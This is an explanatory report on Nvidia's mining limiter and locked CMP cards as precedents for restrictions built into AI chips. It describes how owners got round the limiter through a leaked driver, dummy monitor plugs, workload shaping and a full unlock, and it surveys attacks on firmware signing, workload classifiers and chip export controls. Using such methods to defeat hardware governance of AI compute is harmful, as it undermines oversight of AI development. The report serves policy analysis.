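# Nvidia's mining limiter and digital rights management as precedents for AI restrictions built into chips

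## Restrictions built into chips, and the evidence on how long they last

A restriction is a limit that a maker builds into a device to stop or slow a use the owner may want. For example, some film discs play only on approved players, and some games consoles run only licensed games. Such locks on films, games and consumer devices are usually called digital rights management (DRM). In recent years policy researchers have proposed similar limits for the processors that train and run AI systems. These would, for example, disable a smuggled chip or prevent a treaty partner from secretly exceeding an agreed amount of computing.

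Many of the proposed restrictions on AI chips have not been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms and placed built-in off-switches and hardware-enforced licences among those that are plausible but lack a working prototype. Location tracking is further along. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips must use a tool showing where each chip is, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a tool reports on a chip without slowing it. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on advanced AI chips. A cosponsor recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him that they could build what the bill would require, according to *Nvidia Privately Told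 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Most of the evidence on what happens when owners resist restrictions comes from older ones. One that closely resembles the AI proposals dates from 2021, when Nvidia sold graphics cards meant to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Here, circumvention means any way of regaining the restricted use, whether or not the lock itself breaks. Durability means how long a restriction keeps most of its effect against a given kind of opponent.

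### Why one chip serves games, mining and AI

A graphics processor (GPU) contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers designed it to draw pictures, such as the frames of a game, which require computing the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. The units can share this job because most pixels can be worked out separately. Ethereum mining, which the network abandoned in September 2022, could be divided in the same way. Miners made enormous numbers of independent guesses at a numerical puzzle, and each guess needed many reads from a large table in memory. A neural network mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, and the units can share that work too because each number in the result is a separate sum.

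Recent GPUs have units specialised for multiplying matrices, but games use them too, so a maker cannot block AI simply by leaving them out. It can instead weaken a feature that the unwanted use needs more than other uses do, or try to recognise that use from its pattern of computation and memory traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some customers have bought gaming cards in bulk and connected them to train AI, against Nvidia's terms of service, because the cards may cost less than data-centre chips or fall outside export controls.

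### Where a limit can sit

The outermost place to put a restriction is the driver, the software on the host computer that operates the graphics card. Because the driver is a file on the owner's disk, the owner can edit it, go back to an older version or write a replacement, then share the result with anyone who has the same card.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the card or chip itself. Some of it is stored in a memory chip on the card. In the Linux kernel documentation, *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains that Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the mining-limited cards, stores its start-up security code there. The host computer loads other parts each time the card starts. If the chip ran whatever it received, firmware would be no harder to replace than a driver. Makers therefore use signed firmware, which the chip runs only if it carries the maker's cryptographic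 signature.

A one-time fuse is a bit that the maker sets permanently in the chip at the factory, often to sell one design as several products. The owner cannot reset it from software. But if the chip relies on firmware to read the bit and enforce the restriction, the restriction is no more secure than the firmware.

A maker can also build the limit into the circuit, with fewer arithmetic units or a narrower path to memory. Software cannot restore a missing unit, so an attacker would have to alter the finished silicon. Leaving out a separate part, such as some of the memory or the connector that joins two cards, is often less permanent because a workshop can solder the part on. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. They suggest pairing the components, so that each compares identifiers with the others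 and stops working in a combination the maker never shipped.

### How a chip checks its firmware

The maker signs firmware by using a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is valid for that exact file, but cannot produce a valid signature for a different one. Changing a single bit of the file invalidates the signature.

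On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, the data-centre generations launched in 2022 and 2024, the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives this order of events:

1. When the power comes on, a security coprocessor (a small processor inside the chip that checks signatures and controls protected settings) starts from read-only code that nobody can change.
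2. The driver tells the coprocessor where the next piece of firmware is and passes along a fingerprint of the file, a public key and a signature.
3. The coprocessor checks the signature and runs the firmware only if it fits.
4. That firmware checks and starts the larger program that manages the GPU.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how Ampere cards achieve the same result with more stages and several small controllers. Fixed code verifies one trusted program, which then verifies the rest. In either design, the chip needs an unalterable record of whose key to trust, since a forger could otherwise send a false key along with a false signature. On Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, trust starts from keys fused into the GPU at manufacture, according to a RAND report that Ansari summarises.

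A valid signature shows only who issued the firmware, so a chip will run a faulty version if the maker signed it, or an unrestricted version that the maker signed and released by accident. Old faulty versions also stay usable unless the chip keeps a version counter that can only increase. An attacker with physical access to the chip can try to make it skip the signature check, without breaking the cryptography, by disturbing the supply voltage at the moment of the check.

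The same mechanisms support remote attestation, in which a chip issues a signed statement about the software it is running and a remote party verifies it. Attestation acts as a restriction only if someone attaches a consequence to the result.

### Fixed caps, workload detection and operating licences

Proposals for restricting AI on a chip differ mainly in how much the chip has to know about its user.

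A fixed performance cap doesn't have to identify what a chip is running. It slows every program alike, so nobody can evade it by disguising a program. US export controls set performance thresholds, and a maker can design or cut down a chip to fall below them. The obvious way around a cap is to buy more of the slower chips and connect them. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that static limits also don't help anyone who wants frontier AI to run at full speed most of the time and slow down only when something goes wrong.

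Workload detection with throttling tries to slow only the unwanted use. The throttling looks feasible. In Ma and Forzani's simulation of an Nvidia A100, cutting the chip's shared cache (a pool of fast memory) to one eighth of its size slowed the main calculation in reading a prompt by about 80% and barely slowed the one used in writing the answer. Detection is weaker. Ansari reports classifiers that identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and memory traffic. However, they reached that figure on cooperative cloud systems, and nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work, which is the more important test for a restriction that owners want removed.

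An operating licence is a signed permission, renewed periodically, without which a chip slows down or stops. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The issuer signs a small file that names one chip, carries a sequence number and allows a set amount of work. The chip verifies the file with a public key held in memory that the owner cannot alter. The meter then counts the chip's work, perhaps in clock cycles, and the throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The signature prevents forgery, the chip's identity number stops an owner from using one licence on many chips, and the sequence number prevents reuse. An attacker could still target the meter or the throttle, or cut the power if that erases the count.

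Chipmakers also use such restrictions commercially. Intel, for example, sells licences under the name Intel On Demand that unlock functions already present in its processors. But *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that makers do not usually design such products to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

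Licences that must be renewed have an advantage over most older locks, because the issuer can require a security fix before renewing them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, 2024) lists this among the purposes of the scheme. The owner of a games console, by contrast, can keep it offline on an old, vulnerable firmware version indefinitely. Issuers lose this advantage if someone finds a way to bypass the licence check.

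### Hobbyists, firms and states

The same lock can be strong against one opponent and trivial for another. The three that matter for the precedents differ roughly as follows.

| Opponent | Money | Skill | Physical access | Exposure to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist community | Little per person | A few experts and a great many users | Their own devices, which they can afford to ruin | Some for people who publish tools, little for those who use them |
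| Firm | Millions, weighed against the cost of complying | Hired engineers | Up to many thousands of chips in its own buildings | High wherever it has assets, customers or supply contracts to lose |
| State | Billions for a high priority | National laboratories and intelligence services | Any chip on its territory, and perhaps the supply chain | Almost none at home; sanctions abroad |

Hobbyists have the least money, but they have still seriously weakened digital locks because software is easy to copy. One expert can break a lock and release the method as a download for people who could not have broken it themselves, a pattern security engineers call "break once, run everywhere."

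Ansari's own scheme ranks attackers from commercial actors through well-resourced non-state groups to states, with no category for hobbyists, and links each to a style of attack. Firms mostly use logical attacks, such as altering poorly protected firmware, reshaping a program to escape a classifier or exploiting a flaw in a licence check. Well-resourced non-state groups can add selective physical attacks, such as reading secrets from a chip's power consumption. States can open a chip and rewire it with a focused ion beam, but Ansari judges that even they could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A back door that a state planted during design or manufacture would be more dangerous because it would affect a whole production run. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses a finer scale, matching its protections to five levels of attacker capacity.

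An attacker who must avoid detection has fewer options than its capacity alone would suggest. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a distinction between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In the first, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In the second, they will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In the third, they do not care who knows. A firm that depends on Nvidia for its next order probably belongs in the second group, and a state working on chips inside its own borders may belong in the third. The categories can overlap, since a firm with government backing may have access to state laboratories as well as its own stock of chips.

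### Three ways to measure durability

People who disagree about whether a lock "lasted" often measure different things. One measure is the time to the first break, from a product's release until anyone demonstrates a way around the lock. Another is the time until an ordinary owner can use the break by following instructions or downloading a tool. A third is the share of devices freed, meaning the proportion of restricted devices in use that regained the function.

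A restriction can be broken quickly on one chip and still hold on nearly all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory frees one AI chip a month after launch, by a method that takes two days of bench work per chip. A firm with 10,000 such chips would need 20,000 days of work, or almost 55 years at a single bench, so the share freed would stay near zero. If the laboratory instead recovers a secret that works on every chip and puts it in a file, the whole stock could be free within days.

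For AI policy, the share of chips that are unlocked usually matters most. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) favour firmware that disables smuggled chips. They want to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and do not expect perfect security. A treaty might set a stricter standard, because a few thousand unlocked chips in the wrong hands could matter a great deal. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of about three years, so a lock that holds that long may achieve most of what its designers wanted.

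### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories of consoles, discs and graphics cards are the best source for the first two measures because they give dates and involve real owners with real motives. However, the opponents in them were mostly hobbyists and small businesses, so they provide little direct evidence about states. Benchmark tests are narrower and more exact. They measure how much speed a restriction removes, or a circumvention restores, on a particular card with a particular driver, but not how many owners circumvented the restriction.

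Laboratory attacks show that someone with the chip in hand can break its restrictions at a stated cost. They limit how much security a designer can claim, and that limit is getting stricter because, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, the electron microscopes and ion beams used on chips are getting cheaper. These attacks don't show whether anyone would repeat them ten thousand times.

Market observation, which tracks prices, shipments and court cases, comes closest to measuring the share of devices freed from their restrictions. It also reveals circumvention that leaves the lock intact, which a study of firmware would not predict. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

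Design studies show that engineers could build a mechanism, how much it would slow the chip, and how much silicon it would need. They cannot show that the mechanism would last if they assume that it would. Ma and Forzani assume that a human attacker has physical access to the chip but that nobody can alter the circuits containing the throttle. This assumption is reasonable for studying throttling, but it excludes the question of circumvention.

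These sources overrepresent broken restrictions, because famous breaks are well documented and restrictions that hold leave little record. Some restrictions held only because nobody cared to attack them. The sources also miss some breaks, since a firm or state that defeats a restriction has good reason to keep it secret. Counting well-known cases therefore cannot give a failure rate. Comparing similar devices under similar attack is more informative, particularly where one restriction was broken and another held.

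## A case history of Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021 to 2022

Nvidia announced its mining limiter on 18 February 2021, when gamers could hardly buy a graphics card. Miners were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and a top-end RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day, as Smith and Cutress reported in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021). In response, Nvidia used the limiter to halve the speed at which some of its GeForce gaming cards could mine Ethereum. Nvidia released three versions of the limiter before dropping it in October 2022.

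### Why Ethereum mining had a recognisable pattern

Under Ethash, Ethereum's mining algorithm, a miner picked a trial number, put it through a fixed calculation and checked whether the result fell below a threshold. The network adjusted the threshold so that new blocks of transactions arrived at a regular pace, as the Ethereum project's page *Mining algorithms* explains. Almost every guess failed, so a miner's income depended on the number of guesses per second, or hash rate. Graphics cards make tens of millions of guesses per second, so miners quote hash rate in millions per second (MH/s).

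For each guess, the trial number determined where the program first read from the large table in the card's memory. The program mixed that data into a running result, which determined where it read next. According to the constants in *Ethash Functions*, a reference for programmers, each guess made 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in all. The table started at about 1 GB and grew by about 8 MB every 30,000 blocks. By early 2021 it had passed 4 GB, far more than a graphics chip can hold in its cache.

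A card making 100 million guesses a second therefore had to fetch about 819 GB of data every second from unpredictable locations in memory. It did relatively little arithmetic between reads, so memory speed determined mining speed. *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021) classes this as an intentional bottleneck. It was meant to deny an advantage to specialised mining chips, which can do arithmetic much faster than a graphics card but still have to wait for memory. It kept such chips away until 2018, when the manufacturer Bitmain released one.

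The same design made mining easy to detect. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, pointed out that a program limited by memory bandwidth and made up almost entirely of random reads is easy to distinguish from games and even from other kinds of computing. He had not seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060. Miners could also do little to hide the reads, because each guess required 64 of them and making fewer reads per second meant making fewer guesses.

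Nvidia never published how the limiter recognised the pattern, so the method is less certain. In *How is Lite Hash Rate (LHR) of Nvidia implemented*, a discussion on a forum for reverse engineers, one contributor guessed that the limiter looked for repeated runs of Ethereum's hash function, and another guessed that it reacted to the memory reads.

The cards' behaviour suggests that the limiter monitored programs as they ran. Raevenlord, in *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads*, reported that early RTX 3060 cards started at about 40 MH/s and then slowed to their ceiling, as if detection took time. Miners later found that the limiter also reacted more often the closer a program came to full speed. A simple check of the program's name or code probably wouldn't produce either pattern.

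### The RTX 3060 and the "secure handshake"

Nvidia introduced the limiter with the RTX 3060, a $329 card that went on sale on 25 February 2021. Wuebbling (2021) wrote in Nvidia's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, that the card's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Nvidia did not limit the cards it had already sold. Smith and Cutress thought this was practical, because miners could keep using the existing drivers for those cards, which had no limiter.

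Smith and Cutress doubted that the new card would fare much better. They called the limiter driver-based DRM and warned that miners needed to hack only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060. Bryan Del Rizzo of Nvidia replied on Twitter that it was "not just a driver thing." DV Hardware quoted him as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware kept anyone from removing the limiter. Nvidia did not explain the handshake further. Plausibly, the card checked for a genuine Nvidia driver and would not work normally with an altered one.

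The first report that miners had broken the limiter was false. In March, several gaming and cryptocurrency sites, relying on a Twitter account, wrote that Chinese miners had got past it. For *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter*, The Block checked with Chinese miners and mining pool operators, and none had seen a working method that took the card above 40 MH/s.

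### Vendor error: the 470.05 driver

On 15 March, 18 days after the card went on sale, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) reported that owners could restore full mining speed just by installing a new beta driver, version 470.05. Nvidia had distributed the driver to developers through Microsoft's Windows Insider Program. Two German test sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, independently confirmed the result.

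Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter "in some configurations." It withdrew the download, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that many other sites already carried copies.

The episode does not quite prove TechPowerUp's conclusion that the limiter was purely a matter of the driver and that Nvidia's talk of a handshake was empty. A check for genuine drivers would block an altered one but accept 470.05, which Nvidia had built and released. The handshake may have worked as designed and accepted a driver that then failed to apply the limit. Under either explanation, the owner could mine without the limit.

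The words "in some configurations" mattered to serious miners, who usually ran several cards in one machine and connected the monitor to a cheap one. Andreas Schilling of HardwareLuxx tried an RTX 3060 as the second card in such a machine. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptocurrency Mining Limit Bypassed Using Dummy HDMI* reports that even with driver 470.05, the limiter held the card to 21–22 MH/s, although it could reach 50. Miners soon found that a cheap plug imitating a monitor satisfied the check for a monitor, and users in Korea showed four of the cards mining together at full speed. Gadgetbyte Nepal noted that the driver never appeared for Linux, which experienced miners preferred. Nvidia's mistake therefore probably helped people with a card or two at home more than large mines.

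Nvidia could not undo the mistake on cards it had already sold. Anyone with an early RTX 3060 could keep using driver 470.05 for as long as mining was profitable, though they would miss later driver updates.

### Revised chips and the LHR label

To close the gap, Nvidia had to change the RTX 3060 itself. In May 2021 it began shipping a revised card that had a new identification number in the chip and firmware and did not work with drivers below a minimum version. Gadgetbyte Nepal gives that minimum as 466.27 and says it was meant to block the leaked driver. The minimum alone could not have done so, because the leaked driver had a higher version number, 470.05. The new identifier probably blocked it, because a driver from March would not have recognised a chip that appeared in May. The change worked in tests by the Chinese site Expreview, which Raevenlord reported. The revised card mined at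 about 21 MH/s from the start, and its gaming performance had not changed.

On 18 May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would ship from late May. Earlier cards of these models had been sold without the limiter, so Nvidia's partners labelled the new ones "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) on the box and in shops. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the aim was to get more cards to gamers "at better prices." The most expensive model, the RTX 3090, stayed unrestricted. Smith's reason was that at $1,500 it took longer to earn back its cost and attracted fewer miners.

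Restricted cards made up over 80% of the current-generation GeForce cards that Nvidia shipped in the quarter to 1 August 2021, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. From then on, a miner who wanted a new card usually had to accept a restricted one, pay for an RTX 3090 or buy from another maker.

### Reshaped workloads: NBMiner and T-Rex

The first lasting gain for miners came from a program that did not disable the limiter. In mid-August 2021, a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised LHR cards from 50% of their unrestricted speed to 68–70%, as TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported. The user chose a percentage of the card's unrestricted speed, and the program tried to maintain it. According to the release notes in NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.0*, a higher target made the limiter more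 likely to react. The developers set the default at 68% because cards had run stably at that level for long periods in their tests.

A card that the limiter caught fell to about half speed, while one that stayed just below the detection threshold could run at more than two thirds of full speed. This gap probably reflects a trade-off that any such detector faces. If Nvidia had set the threshold lower, it would have caught the slower miners but also risked slowing games or other legitimate programs.

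Nvidia could still respond through the driver. The release notes list one Windows driver, 471.11, on which the method did not work. But the owner chooses which driver to install from those the card's firmware allows, and a miner has little reason to choose one that reduces mining income.

T-Rex, another mining program, mined Ethereum at the speed the limiter allowed and used the remaining 30% of the card's capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The Taiwanese site KOCPC described it as the only program at the time that could use the whole card. But mining two coins took a lot of memory, and some cards with less than 8 GB struggled. Miners preferred Ethereum because it usually earned more than the second coin, so T-Rex reduced the loss from the limiter but didn't eliminate it.

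Both methods count as circumvention even though the limiter stayed in place and kept working. They spread easily because miners already used downloaded programs, so one developer's discovery reached thousands of owners as an ordinary software update.

### Theft from the vendor, and an unlocker that was malware

In February 2022 a developer calling himself Sergey announced a tool on the code-sharing site GitHub that would supposedly restore full speed to LHR cards. Before its planned release, HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker Tool?* warned that it would need specially modified drivers, which users would have to get from him. Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer, two large hardware and gaming sites, ran articles about the tool, which did not remove the limiter. A day later both sites had to warn readers that it was malware, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Utility promising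 to restore mining performance on Nvidia GPUs actually malware* (2022).

This was the second widely circulated false report that the limiter had been broken. Dating the limiter's defeat from this report would put it more than two months too early, and dating it from the false report about Chinese miners would put it more than a year too early. Fake tools also give a restriction some unintended protection, because cautious owners learn to distrust downloads that promise to remove it.

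In late February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole around a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including source code for drivers and firmware. TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022) reported on 28 February that the group was also advertising a complete workaround for the second version of the limiter. The group first demanded that Nvidia issue firmware removing the limiter from all its 30-series cards, and threatened to publish a folder of hardware designs if it did not. On 1 March it added a demand that Nvidia make its drivers open source, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022).

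Lapsus$ asked $1 million for its workaround and said buyers would not have to replace the card's firmware, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers try to cash in on crypto mining tool for Nvidia GPUs*. The offer conflicted with the ransom demand, since nobody would have paid for the tool if Nvidia had given in. Nvidia refused, and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reported.

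It is unclear whether the workaround existed. By May the police had apparently arrested members of the group, and PC Gamer inferred in *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* that they had not had the chance to publish it. The theft therefore does not prove that anyone circumvented the limiter, but it does show a risk that a chip's own defences cannot remove. An attacker could learn from source code exactly what the detector measures. Stealing a signing key would be worse, because the thief could then issue firmware that the cards accept as Nvidia's own.

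### NiceHash's full unlock

NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced on 7 May 2022 that its program QuickMiner could restore full Ethereum speed on most LHR cards. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported the news the next day. Tests supported the claim this time. Tom's Hardware ran an RTX 3080 Ti at 108–110 MH/s, up from 77. PC Gamer reported that the Polish site Benchmark.pl got 117 MH/s from the same model, up from 85–88.

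The starting speeds in these tests were around 70–75% of the final ones. Raevenlord had reported a leaked test from around the card's launch that put the same model at 58 MH/s, or about half the final speed. By May 2022 the partial workarounds had become normal, and the full unlock removed only what was left of the limit.

NiceHash did not explain its method, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to block, as Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggested. It may have found a better way to shape the workload or a flaw in the driver, but there is no way to tell. The announcement came ten weeks after the Lapsus$ theft. This timing raises suspicion of a link but does not prove one, because miners had been working on the problem for over a year.

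At first, the unlock ran only on Windows and only for Ethash, and a few owners of the RTX 3060 said it made no difference to their cards. It also failed on the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, two models from early 2022 that carried a third version of the limiter. In the Tom's Hardware test, the 12 GB card stayed at about 65 MH/s.

NiceHash soon got around most of the third version too. Its update recovered 90% of full mining speed on the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, bringing the 3080 to about 104 MH/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022). Nvidia had improved the limiter twice by then, but could apply each improvement only to cards it had not yet sold.

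### The end of Ethereum mining and of the limiter

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum stopped using mining, which left the limiter with nothing important to restrict. In a change called the Merge, people who pledge coins as security took over from miners in confirming transactions (Locke, 2022, *Ethereum completes ambitious merge upgrade to proof-of-stake model*).

Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reports that the Windows driver 522.25 and the Linux driver 520.56.06 both came without it. The release notes did not mention the change. The public learned of it from a Reddit user's test, which TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on 13 October. PC Gamer repeated the test on Ethereum Classic, a smaller coin with a nearly identical algorithm. Its *Nvidia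 kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate from 75 to 103 MH/s.

Nvidia's quiet removal of the limiter is the best public clue to how it was built. A software update lifted the limit without any change to the cards' silicon, so the driver, or firmware that the driver loads into the card at start-up, must have controlled whether the card was slowed down. The parts that the owner could not easily change seem to have served mainly to enforce the use of a suitable driver. Del Rizzo's statement and the sceptics' description of driver-based DRM were both partly right.

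### What a 100 MH/s card lost

The dates make it possible to estimate how much mining the limiter prevented. The estimate assumes that a miner bought the LHR version of a card on 25 May 2021, ran it constantly, mined only Ethereum and installed each new program on the day of its release. Without a limit, the card could make 100 million attempts a second, roughly the rate of an RTX 3080.

| Period | Length | Speed | Loss |
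|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May to 15 August 2021 | 2.7 months | 50 MH/s | 50% |
| 15 August 2021 to 7 May 2022 | 8.7 months | 70 MH/s | 30% |
| 7 May to 15 September 2022 | 4.3 months | 100 MH/s | None |

Over these 16 months the card would have averaged about 75 MH/s, so the limiter prevented a quarter of the possible attempts. The owner probably lost a larger share of the possible income, because the months at full speed came when Ethereum was cheap. Cibean reports in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* that Ethereum's price in early May 2022 was half its peak. Excluding those last months, the loss is about 35%. Mining a second coin with T-Rex would have reduced the loss.

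The first partial break on these cards came less than three months after they went on sale and cut the loss in mining speed from 50% to 30%. The limiter therefore kept more than half of its effect until NiceHash's release, a little over 11 months after the cards went on sale. Those 11 months were almost three quarters of the time between the start of sales and the end of Ethereum mining. On the first RTX 3060, the limiter lasted only 18 days for an owner with one card and a Windows computer.

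The full unlock was worth little by the time it arrived. Tom's Hardware put the profit from an RTX 3080 Ti at about $3.50 a day in May 2022, so the extra 30% or so of speed was worth roughly a dollar a day. Over the four months of Ethereum mining that remained, that would have come to about $130 per card, even if the price of Ethereum had held.

### Whether the limiter helped gamers

The limiter did not increase the supply of graphics cards, so it could help gamers only by making mining a poor enough investment that miners bought fewer cards.

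Halving the RTX 3060's mining speed was probably not enough to deter miners in early 2021. By Smith and Cutress's figures, an RTX 3090 mined at 121 MH/s and earned about $15 a day, or 12 cents per MH/s. At that rate, an RTX 3060 limited to 22 MH/s would earn about $2.70 a day and pay back its list price in four months, compared with a little over three months for the unrestricted RTX 3090. These estimates leave out differences in electricity use and the inflated prices that most buyers paid. Still, they suggest that the limiter turned an exceptional investment into an ordinary one, which miners short of cards might well accept. Smith and Cutress had argued that miners would keep outbidding gamers while Ethereum stayed above roughly $1,000.

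Miners told the magazine PCMag in January 2022 that the limiter had not stopped them. Digital Money Box's *Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate Tech to Stop Crypto Miners 'Was Pointless'* (2022) summarises the interviews. A miner from Colorado called the limiter pointless, and another, who had bought 30 restricted RTX 3060 cards, said they had been no cheaper than other cards. NiceHash told PCMag that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all." All of them had an interest in the answer, and interviews with owners of the cards would have missed anyone who had decided against buying one. The combined hash rate of all Ethereum miners was also at a record that month, which shows that the limiter had not stopped mining from growing, although the hash rate might have been even higher without it.

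Nvidia's sales figures are also inconclusive about whether the limiter deterred miners. Its gaming revenue in the quarter to August 2021 was 85% higher than a year earlier, but the accounts do not separate gamers from miners who bought gaming cards. In the quarter to the end of January 2022, gaming brought in $3.42 billion and Nvidia's dedicated mining cards only $24 million, which HotHardware took as a sign that the limiter was a weak deterrent. Miners may still have preferred gaming cards, but they may also have been buying fewer cards of any kind. Nvidia said in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had "limited visibility" into how far mining affected demand. There is some reason to treat that statement with caution, because the SEC, the US markets regulator, found in an order that during an earlier boom Nvidia had information showing mining to be a significant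 factor in its gaming growth, and faulted what the company had told investors.

Prices followed the coin market more closely than they followed the state of the limiter. They eased in the summer of 2021, when the second version was new and mostly intact. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Series Mining Hashrate Limit Partially Bypassed* described them in August as only then returning to normal. But Ethereum had fallen sharply in May, so either that or the limiter could explain the change. The events of 2022 are a better test, because if the limiter had been holding prices down, its defeat that May should have pushed them up. Prices had been falling since at least the start of the year, and after NiceHash's second unlock Tom's Hardware still described prices and supply as better than ever. In October, TechPowerUp attributed cheaper cards to the crash in coin prices and the Merge.

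This test also has a weakness, because miners in May 2022 knew that Ethereum mining would soon end, which made even an unrestricted card a bad purchase. The unlock might have raised prices if it had come a year earlier. Comparing what buyers paid in mid-2021 for restricted and unrestricted versions of the same card would be a better test, since the two were equally good for games. On the available evidence, the limiter probably moved some cards from miners to gamers in its first months, but too few to change prices noticeably.

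Nvidia may have gained more from the limiter than gamers did. After the previous mining boom ended in 2018, used cards from miners had flooded the market and hurt sales of new ones. Smith pointed out that keeping miners away from GeForce cards would prevent a repeat. Gamers willing to wait might have preferred another surplus of used cards.

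## Tests on Nvidia cards with locked computing performance

On the day Nvidia announced the mining limiter, it announced a line of cards for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP). Their restriction was the opposite of the limiter's, since they mined at full speed but did most other things badly. The fastest of them, the CMP 170HX, went on sale in the second half of 2021. An early listing priced it at $4,500 (Tyson, *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*, 2021).

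The 170HX uses the GA100, the same chip as the A100, which was then Nvidia's best data-centre GPU for AI. Nvidia kept the capabilities needed for mining and restricted most of those needed for AI, which makes the card the closest precedent for a lock on AI performance. The restrictions mattered little to the first owners, who had bought the card for mining. After Ethereum mining ended in September 2022, they could hardly use it for AI, despite its powerful chip.

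### What Nvidia cut, and where the limits sat

Nvidia did not slow the memory, since Ethereum mining depends on it. The most damaging cut was to a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c in one step and which neural networks rely on for their sums. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, an owner's review with tests from October 2023, put the card's multiply-add speed at 0.39 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) for ordinary 32-bit numbers (FP32), less than an up-to-date desktop processor can reach.

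*Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) lists the card as having 4,480 cores running at up to 1.41 GHz. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the card's full speed is 4,480 × 2 × 1.41 billion, or 12.6 TFLOPS. The owner's exact reading, 0.3948 TFLOPS, is 1/32 of that. Separate multiplications and additions reached 6.3 TFLOPS, about the most that 4,480 cores can do at one operation per cycle. Nvidia therefore seems to have slowed multiply-adds 32-fold without slowing separate multiplications and additions.

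This throttle slowed one instruction wherever it occurred, so unlike the mining limiter, it did not have to detect what a program was doing. Nvidia did not risk slowing its customers' mining, because mining uses whole-number arithmetic, which ran at close to full speed.

Nvidia also cut the card's memory, computing units and connections. It sold the card with 8 or 10 GB of usable memory, but the 8 GB version carries five memory stacks totaling 80 GB, as Ernicke explains in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*. Only 70 of the chip's 128 computing units were active, compared with 108 in an A100. The card lacked NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between cards.

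Data moved between the card and its host computer at only 0.85 GB per second, for two reasons. A limit in the chip held the connection to the first and slowest generation of PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a graphics card and its host. Nvidia had also left 12 of the 16 lanes without the capacitors they need, so only four worked.

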